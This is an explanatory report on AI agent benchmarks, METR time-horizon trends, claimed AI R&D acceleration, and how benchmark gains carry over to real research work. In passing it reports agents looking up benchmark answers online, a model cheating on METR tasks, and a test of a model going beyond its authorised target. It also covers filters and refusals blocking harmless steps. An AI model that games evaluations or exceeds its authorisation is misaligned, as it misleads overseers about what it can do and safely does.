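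The specialised harness scored higher than the general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The general-purpose harness cost less in 20 of the 24 comparisons. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use harness and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, so using only one of these harnesses would have favoured one company's models.

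A leaderboard that omits costs doesn't show when agents with similar accuracy differ widely in price. On eight of the nine benchmarks, a cheaper run was at least as accurate as the most expensive one. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost $1,577 and GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

Kapoor and colleagues also compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. The abstract describes this as reduced accuracy in most runs, but those 21 include ties. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the finding may not hold for newer ones. For example, Astra's score in the Standard harness mostly rose with reasoning effort.

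The team then used language models to search the records of runs for problems that didn't show in the scores. On AssistantBench, a web-research test, they found eight cases where an agent had found the benchmark's answers online. On that test and two others, agents met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. They also found an error in a harness for TAU-bench, a customer-service test. The worked examples in the harness's instructions included real test tasks, which gave away answers, so Kapoor and colleagues discarded those results.

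### Refusals and safety filters

An agent also scores zero when it declines to answer. AssistantBench instructs agents not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the right information but withheld its answer because it wasn't sure the evidence was sufficient. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a web benchmark gives the same zero to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

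Safety filters can lower scores in a similar way. A filter meant to block dangerous requests may also stop a harmless step, particularly in cybersecurity or biology, where legitimate work can resemble misuse. The risk grows with the number of steps. If a filter wrongly stopped one step in 1,000 and each stop ended the run, about 21% of 239-step runs would fail for that reason alone.

Evaluators need a version of the model with the filters off to measure what it can do without their interference. For its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received both the final model and a "railfree" version, which presumably had fewer safety restrictions. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also reports a test of GPT-5.6 Sol "without production safeguards", which measured how often the model went beyond its authorised target. Neither account compares scores on the same tasks with and without filters, so the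 size of the effect is unclear. A score with the filters off better measures a model's ability, but customers use the filtered version.

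## How fast have scores improved since 2024?

Agents' time horizon reportedly doubles every 3.6 months, according to the newest estimate, which METR published on November 20, 2026. The estimate is based on TH2, a second suite of tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added. Newsroom America describes the new tasks as far longer than those in the original suite, and some of them as more open-ended. METR can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with the original suite, and Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that level in the spring.

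If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year. METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was a doubling every seven months, which gives three- to fourfold growth a year. Other estimates of the doubling time are 89 days, 131 days and four months. These estimates differ mostly because they cover different periods and tasks, so a shorter doubling time in a newer report doesn't by itself mean that progress has sped up.

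### Horizons by model

The table shows METR's 50% time horizons, with 95% intervals in brackets. METR replaced its original suite in January 2026 with an enlarged one called Time Horizon 1.1.

| Model | Released | Original suite (TH1) | Enlarged suite (TH1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9 min (4–18) | 5 min (3–10) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min (28–94) | 60 min (32–106) |
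| o3 | April 2025 | 94 min (48–165) | 121 min (74–201) |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 min (44–144) | 101 min (58–170) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 109 min (48–235) | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 min (68–281) | 214 min (117–480) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 122 min (59–252) | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 min (81–411) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 min (110–1,268) | 320 min (170–729) |
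| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | – | at least 16 hours |

On the enlarged suite, the horizon rose from 5 minutes for GPT-4o to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out about 18 months later. That is six doublings, or one about every 3.1 months. Both values predate METR's March 2026 correction, which shortened recent horizons by up to 20%. Cutting Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% would still leave 5.7 doublings, or one about every 3.2 months.

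The intervals are too wide to rank neighbouring models; those for o3 and Claude Opus 4, for example, overlap almost completely. They are widest for the strongest models because the suite has few long tasks. On the original suite, which had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. With 31 such tasks, it is 2.3 times, according to METR. The series becomes unreliable again after Mythos Preview. METR's June figure of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol depends almost entirely on how METR counts runs in which the model cheated.

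METR also has no horizon for some models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, and says that one evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. The trend is therefore based on the best models METR has measured, which may not have been the best available at the time.

Some of the differences between the two suites' estimates come from the software. In January, METR also moved its tests from Vivaria, its own framework, to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. On the original tasks, this move alone lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164 minutes. Only GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly differently in the two frameworks, and both did better in Vivaria. METR attributes most of the change in its estimates to the new tasks and to chance.

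### Why the doubling times differ

METR's January figures make it possible to separate the effect of the period from that of the tasks.

| Models included | Original suite | Enlarged suite | Growth per year, enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 onward | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 onward | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

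The measured growth rate depends on the starting date because growth has been uneven. On the enlarged suite, the first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. GPT-4o, released fourteen months later, had a horizon of 5 minutes, which is only half a doubling. A trend that starts in 2024 leaves out most of this slow period.

The new tasks also steepened the trend, because they lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of recent ones. METR thinks the added tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the two suites measure slightly different trends. The figure for 2019 onward stayed at 196 days partly because METR reused the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of running those models on the enlarged suite.

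Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between task lengths of about 2 and 30 minutes. This probably explains little of the faster growth, even though most of the models that crossed that range did so in 2024 and early 2025, because Nguyen and Fithian's direct estimates of ability follow METR's series almost exactly.

Forecasts depend heavily on which of these rates is used. Over two years, a doubling time of 89 days multiplies the horizon by about 300, while one of 131 days multiplies it by about 48. The 89-day figure is based on the shortest period and the fewest models, and METR gives no interval for it. Doubling times of four months (about 122 days) and TH2's reported 3.6 months (about 110 days) both fall inside METR's interval for 2023 onward. Both are compatible with a growth rate that has been steady for several years, apart from the slower period around GPT-4.

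Tests outside METR's suite suggest a similar pace. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score for each model. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that METR's 80% horizon doubles with about every five points on this index. Epoch AI puts the index's growth at 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI, using its own version, puts it at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By that rule, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months at Epoch AI's rate and every 3.7 months at OpenAI's. These estimates are not fully independent of METR's results, because the rule of thumb comes from models that METR tested.

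### A different horizon, a different speed

The measured growth rate depends as much on how the horizon is defined as on the period. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's human participants. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

Both figures come from the same runs. To see how they can differ so much, suppose that the model's log-odds of success fall with task length at a slope *β*, and people's at a gentler slope *β*ₚ. If *h* and *h*ₚ are their 50% horizons, the two curves cross at a length *c*, where

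ln *c* = (*β* ln *h* − *β*ₚ ln *h*ₚ) / (*β* − *β*ₚ)

If the slopes stay the same, each doubling of the ordinary horizon *h* adds *β* / (*β* − *β*ₚ) doublings to the crossing point *c*. The two reported rates differ by a factor of 3.6 (6.8 / 1.9), which matches this formula if the human curve is 72% as steep as the model's. Each doubling of *h* then multiplies *c* by about twelve.

The closer the two slopes are, the faster the crossing point moves for the same improvement. The crossing point may be a reasonable way to judge when a model overtakes METR's participants, but its doubling time is a poor measure of how fast the model is improving.

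Fitting a trend also requires choosing its shape. For models released up to March 2025, METR compared a straight line, an exponential curve and a hyperbolic curve, which rises towards infinity at a particular date. The exponential fitted much better than the other two. METR doesn't fit a curve that levels off, because it has seen no slowdown, and without one, small differences in the data would produce very different ceilings. The comparison ended before most of the models in the table came out, so it can't show whether growth since then has been faster than exponential.

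### How much do errors in the human times matter?

METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exact, even when it comes from a few people or from an estimate. In a forum post of November 29, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons and doubling times with the uncertainty in those human times included. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

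The horizons themselves were much less stable. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened their confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The true value of a 16-hour horizon could then be about 7 hours or 37 hours.

The doubling time hardly changes because an error that affects all tasks equally cancels out. At four months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 equals about five months of progress. A 10% change in a four-month doubling time would put it between 3.6 and 4.4 months, so different treatments of the data could explain the gap between the older figure of four months and TH2's 3.6.

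METR drops failed human attempts from its data. Accounting for them raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas Witkin's objections to the same data would make the models look worse.

An error in the recorded times that grows with task length would affect the doubling time, and ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one such error with the public data. If METR's strongest participants took the hardest tasks, the recorded times for long tasks are too short relative to those for short ones. Correcting them would lengthen the horizons of recent models most and make progress look faster. Witkin's argument about expert knowledge implies the opposite error, that the recorded times for long tasks are too long. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check. AI wrote nearly all the code for the reanalysis, which ErnestScribbler has published, so others can check it for mistakes.

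### The same tasks, newer models

A simpler way to measure progress is to compare successive models on the same tasks. OSWorld, released in April 2024, has 369 tasks in which an agent operates a desktop computer, for example to edit a spreadsheet or change a setting. People completed 72.4% of them. SWE-bench Verified was released in August 2024, and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026.

| Task set | First score | Later scores |
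|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 12.2%, April 2024 | 75.0%, March 2026 (GPT-5.4, on a repaired version) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33.2%, August 2024 (GPT-4o) | 80.9%, November 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5); 98.2%, autumn 2026 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 0.5%, March 2026 | 7.8%, mid-2026 (GPT-5.6 Sol); 62.7%, September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) |

None of these rises looks slow. OSWorld scores rose from a sixth of the human level to slightly above it in two years, and repairs to the tasks probably explain only a small part of the increase. On SWE-bench Verified, the failure rate fell from 66.8% to 1.8%, although some of the later gains probably came from models having seen the answers in training.

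The slope of METR's success curve allows a rough comparison between these gains and time horizons. On METR's tasks, doubling the horizon adds about 0.585 to the log-odds of success. OSWorld's rise from 12.2% to 75.0% adds 3.07, which would correspond to 5.3 doublings in 23 months, or one every 4.4 months. SWE-bench Verified's rise from 33.2% to 80.9% adds 2.14, which would correspond to 3.7 doublings in 15 months, or one every 4.1 months.

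Both results are close to METR's later estimates, but the match could be partly luck because the calculation applies a slope from METR's tasks to OSWorld. If OSWorld's tasks are more alike in difficulty than METR's, each doubling would raise the score by more, so the same rise would represent fewer doublings.

ARC-AGI-3 has no such conversion, because its score isn't a pass rate. Its rise of 62 points in six months shows how suddenly a score near zero can increase. The benchmark was also new, so developers had probably done little to prepare their models for it before March. The 62.7% may be out of date, because GPT-6 Astra is no longer the newest model in its series. Zvi reviewed GPT-6.2 Astra in late November in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

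### How harder tests hide the gains

As agents approach the maximum score on a benchmark, developers replace it with a harder one, and reported scores drop. OSWorld opened at 12.2% in 2024, and agents overtook people on it within the next two and a half years. Its successor, OSWorld 2.0, opened at 20.6%, and GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, opened at 12% in November 2026. Comparing only opening scores can therefore make it look as if agents have barely improved.

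Developers' announcements can give the same impression. Zvi lists nine benchmarks from the launch graphs for GPT-6.2 Astra, including Agents' Last Exam, Frontier Code 2.0 and version 5.0.1 of an Artificial Analysis index. OSWorld, SWE-bench Verified and ARC-AGI-3 are not among them. Newer tests are better for comparing current models, but they can't measure improvement since 2024.

Evaluators can connect an old test to its replacement by running some of the same models on both, as METR did when it retested 14 of its 33 models on the enlarged suite. Without a model in common, they can't put the two tests' scores on one scale. Suppose a model scores 75% on OSWorld and 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0, and that progress raises the log-odds of success equally on both. A later model that scores 40% on the new test would then score about 88% on the old one, so the same improvement would appear as a gain of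 19 points on the new test and 13 on the old.

The Epoch Capabilities Index extends this idea to many benchmarks. It estimates how hard each benchmark is using models that were tested on several of them, so newer models don't have to be tested on benchmarks where they would score nearly perfectly. The strongest claim that progress sped up in 2026 is based on AECI, Anthropic's version of the index.

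### Has 2026 been faster?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks with the company, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI.

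AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic made "roughly two years of historical progress over the last year". If growth in time horizons sped up by the same factor of 1.9, a doubling time of four months would fall to 2.1 months. TH2's reported doubling time of 3.6 months doesn't rule that out, since a trend fitted over a longer period would average the faster year with slower ones. TH2's trend may also leave out Anthropic's unreleased models.

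METR had data on three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. Zvi explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with public models alone, progress could look like a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same pace before and after it. Adding the unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times and made a single jump a less convincing explanation.

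The estimate is sensitive to how the data are analyzed. Other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 times the earlier rate, which would be almost no acceleration, to 2.9 times. METR says it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the gap. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later growth, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Less tuning would explain lower scores at any one time, but it would explain a difference in growth only if the amount of tuning also changed over time.

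### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, which was about 100 pages long in full, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He accepted that removing them makes METR's work harder to check. METR also says Anthropic refused a few of its data requests.

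Outsiders therefore can't test the main conclusion. METR acknowledges that much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers are unsure how to combine it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who says the report "is missing too much". It also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who agrees that the debate needs much more concrete evidence.

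METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it received free use of the company's models and depends on the company for access. These ties might make METR reluctant to publish unwelcome findings, but they don't obviously bias its estimate of speed upward. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports one finding that was awkward for Anthropic, METR's judgment that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. Zvi writes that METR's staff hadn't expected a result like this, and notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

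### What could have caused it?

METR attributes most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI's help with Anthropic's research, though it says this share is substantially uncertain. If the pace of progress doubled and 80% of the increase came from AI, the pace would have risen by about 20% without it. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since then.

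Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect on their own work. In interviews and informal polls, those using the company's best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Research as a whole may not speed up as much, because people may still have to wait for experiments and may spend the saved time on less valuable work. Self-reports are also a weak measure of productivity. The size of the figure therefore adds little to METR's case, though its growth is consistent with AI contributing more.

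Naam's simpler explanation for much of the rise is that Anthropic started behind the leading models and caught up. A company that is behind can copy methods that others have shown to work, so it may improve faster than the frontier for a while. The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this explanation, as does OpenAI's growth of 16.4 points a year, which is only 1.17 times Epoch AI's longer-run rate of 14. That comparison is rough, since the two companies use different versions of the index and the periods overlap. Catching up can't explain continued fast growth after Anthropic reached the front, and the public report leaves out most of the evidence about its newest internal models.

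**Greater spending** may account for much of the rest. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but leave open how much came from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing used for training was not the cause. Both can be true, because companies can also spend more on staff, data and computing for experiments. But if experiments and AI assistance increased at the same time, their contributions are hard to separate.

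Training on tasks with checkable answers could explain why scores have grown faster since 2024 than before, whether or not growth sped up again in 2026. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The method works best where a program can check the result. Newsroom America credits it for the gains in coding and mathematics, and notes that it is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. METR's time horizons and most of the benchmarks in the Epoch index are based mainly on checkable tasks, so they would show the full benefit. Models still did worse on METR's new tests of judgment than they do at coding.

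Some of this growth might be temporary. If reinforcement learning used 5% of a company's training computation and grew tenfold a year while the total grew threefold, its share would reach 17% after one year and 56% after two. By the third year, it would need more computation than the company had. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total, and progress might slow unless researchers found more efficient methods. The published trends show no such slowdown through November 2026. METR also saw no evidence that computing, data or research ideas would seriously limit progress at Anthropic over the next twelve months, but it isn't confident in that assessment, which changed several times as it received more information.

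## Do higher scores carry over to real work?

OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, twice the share in March. This suggests that at least some of the progress on benchmarks carries over to real work. But agents have done worse in trials of judgment and open-ended research.

### What the tasks leave out

The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that most benchmarks use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. At work, one task often depends on another, and the goal may be unclear or change along the way. People may also disagree afterwards about whether the job was done well.

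Suppose a company asks an engineer to make its website faster. She may have to find out which page customers are complaining about, get another team's permission to change it, and decide whether a faster page is worth losing a feature that a large client uses. In a benchmark, the agent would get a copy of the slow page and a target load time, so the test would cover the programming but none of the work that came before it.

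Some benchmarks include conditions of real work that others lack. Vending-Bench 2 has dishonest suppliers and a limited budget, and the online services in ClawMark change while the agent works. METR's tasks have fewer of these features. According to METR, as quoted by Witkin, few of its tasks require an agent to use a limited resource efficiently, and automatic scoring leaves less room for open-ended answers and value judgments.

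Mistakes in a sandbox also do little real harm, and a score may not show how serious they would be elsewhere. An agent that deletes a customer database may score zero, the same as one that gets a file format wrong, although only the first mistake could ruin a company. Two agents with the same pass rate could therefore pose very different risks.

Real work can also be easier than a benchmark because the agent can get help. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), people stepped in at least once during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over the previous six months.

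### OpenAI's figures on its own research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 18 estimates how often agents succeed without such help. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied widely by type of work. The table includes the rates for technical questions and for building environments from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

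| Kind of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing the software that runs trained models for users | 25% |

Success rates also differ across broader task categories. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives estimates for August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

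OpenAI said in September that it estimated success by having an AI agent classify the outcome of each task, and that it grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed. It excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, and its graph omitted success rates based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Naam notes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that OpenAI updated its method for the November report, so some of these details may have changed.

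Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes can change the measured success rate a lot. If OpenAI couldn't classify one task in five and 46% of the others succeeded, the success rate for all tasks could be anywhere from 37% to 57%.

OpenAI also warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la…* (2026). Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on tasks that involve writing software to run models. If monitoring grows from a quarter of this work to half, overall success rises from 38.5% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. But researchers may also delegate harder work as they come to trust agents more, in which case the figures would understate the improvement.

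OpenAI evaluated its own models here, on tasks that outsiders can't inspect. It has a commercial interest in showing progress, though it also published the rates that look bad.

OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. If agents complete only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own, as in the November figures, they probably need a lot of that direction on jobs lasting days.

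OpenAI's researchers evidently still find agents useful. In October, the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices. Infobae reports that in an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. The poll was small and the choice was hypothetical, but it suggests that an agent can be very useful to someone who supervises it, even if it often fails when left alone.

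### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI, nine at Google

Naam draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from OpenAI's data. He estimates that for agents to succeed 80% of the time, tasks can last no longer than about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart when it released Gemini Argon.

Naam compares these lengths with 80% horizons extrapolated from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The extrapolated horizon is roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its 16 minutes, and roughly six hours for Google, 41 times its nine minutes. He concludes that the benchmark charts are badly misleading about real work. He also says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.

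OpenAI acknowledges such a gap. Newsroom America reports that the company's models do worse on tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite, and that people disagree about what the difference means.

Part of Naam's gap comes from the extrapolation. The longest 80% horizon METR has measured directly is 3.1 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is about 12 times OpenAI's figure and 21 times Google's. Mythos Preview is an older model, though, so the gap for current models is probably larger.

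Naam raised OpenAI's figure to 16 minutes to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the agents' tools. This seems fair, because benchmark builders try to remove such faults from their tasks. Without the adjustment, the gap would be wider.

**Whose time is measured** could explain much more of the gap. METR's task lengths reflect how long skilled people take when they are new to the code, whereas OpenAI's researchers may know well the systems they give agents to work on. Naam mentions an estimate that an expert can be up to ten times as fast as a generally skilled programmer, which fits METR's small comparison of contractors with its own staff. Dividing Naam's gaps by ten leaves factors of 3.3 and 4.1. If horizons double every four months, those factors equal seven or eight months of progress, compared with 20 or 21 months for the original gaps.

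That correction is right only if the companies estimated an expert's time. OpenAI's September report describes its times only as estimates for "a human". If OpenAI's classifier estimated an ordinary engineer's time, most of the gap would remain, and the messiness of real work would be a more likely explanation.

Naam's claim that the gap is growing is harder to reconcile with the rise in OpenAI's success rates. Given the slope of METR's success curve, the rise from 23% to 46% corresponds to 1.8 doublings of the time horizon, and the rise from 13% to 35% corresponds to 2.2. Both rises took seven months, so the implied time horizon doubled every 3.2 to 3.9 months, about as fast as on METR's own tasks.

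Success on long tasks can rise quickly while the 80% horizon barely moves, if success rates start to fall less steeply as tasks get longer. The figures in the table come from applying METR's formula to OpenAI's two success rates for each month, using task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of the two ranges.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
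| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon grew by only a few minutes. The log-odds of success rose more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve. The October figure of 16 minutes matches Naam's partly by coincidence, since his includes an adjustment and this one doesn't.

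These 80% horizons are also fragile, because they come from extending a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If agents had done slightly worse on the longer tasks in October, completing 33% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes instead of 16, making them look much more reliable on short tasks. The 50% horizon would hardly have changed.

Naam is probably right that agents are much less reliable on real research tasks than the extrapolations suggest, but his evidence doesn't show that their ability on those tasks is growing slowly. Slow growth at 80% reliability matters to anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, but it matters less where people check the work. Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up research there mainly by assisting people rather than by working fully on its own, according to METR's report, as quoted by Zvi.

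### Is 50% too low a bar?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote *Misplaced panic over AI progress* in response to excitement over METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview. He calls the 50% success threshold for judging agents arbitrary and argues that it doesn't address reliability, which he considers generative AI's main problem. He also points out that METR's tasks cover only software and last a day or two at most, while a software engineer may oversee projects that take months or years.

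METR's 80% horizons address part of this objection. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is less than a fifth as long as its 50% horizon, so the headline figure does overstate what the model can do reliably. But METR's 80% horizons have risen at a similar rate, so the 50% threshold doesn't explain the trend. Marcus accepts that the two graphs have the same general shape. Neither graph shows how agents would do in jobs that need 95% or 99% success, and he is right that METR has no good measurements at those levels.

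How much a success rate of 50% is worth depends on how long it takes to check the work. Suppose a person needs *T* hours to do a task and *c* hours to check an agent's attempt, and has to do the whole task herself if the attempt fails. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, delegating the task costs her on average

*c* + (1 − *p*) × *T*

hours, so she saves time only if *c* is less than *p* × *T*. With a four-hour task and a 50% success rate, she comes out ahead if checking takes less than two hours. If it takes half an hour, she saves an hour and a half on average. This leaves out the price of the agent and any mistakes she misses.

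Checking an agent's work may take longer than it seems. According to TechRadar's report on OpenAI's November update, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. If an agent's answers go straight to customers, nobody checks them, so a 50% success rate would be far too low for most purposes.

Marcus also guessed that Mythos would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of online work. A low score would support his view that skill at METR's software tasks doesn't extend to most jobs.

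### Tests closer to the job

Human reviewers can find problems that automatic tests miss, such as working code that is hard for other people to understand or extend. METR found that maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project, would reject about half of the code changes that pass SWE-bench's tests. If that share held for an agent that scores 80%, maintainers would accept only about 40% of its changes.

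OpenAI's audit found the opposite error, with some SWE-bench tests rejecting correct fixes. The two kinds of error don't simply cancel out, because a maintainer's objection to one change doesn't fix a faulty test for another. Maintainers also reject changes written by people, so an agent's rejection rate is most informative when compared with a human one.

Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work in November 2026, and none met the standard it sets for employees. This test is more demanding than a benchmark of isolated tasks. However, a model that falls just short of the standard fails the same as a useless one, so the result alone doesn't show how much of the work the models could take over.

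Kinniment and colleagues at METR tested models' judgment on tasks relevant to automating AI research. Newsroom America describes one task in which models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and didn't consider any of them useful. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The designs have improved, though. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. METR's staff still found none of the designs useful, possibly because a design can meet a minimum standard without being worth using. The ratings are too coarse to give a growth rate, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on work like this to remain hard to establish.

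An even more open-ended test is to give an agent a research question that experts have already spent months on. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two such trials, which it calls "shadow evaluations". The questions came from two unpublished AI papers, whose authors wrote down their main research questions for agents to investigate. Each agent had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't find the answers online or remember them from training.

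The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. They found some of the proposed research directions impressive, but the agents had quickly dropped them based on poor or artificial data. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. They also finished with hours to spare and more than half of their budget for model use unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it. Agents on MLE-bench had also stopped too early in 2024.

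Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But the logs provide some support for their criticisms. The agents had used AI tools to review their drafts, and those reviews raised many of the same problems the experts found later. The agents then added caveats to their findings and carried on with the same unpromising research.
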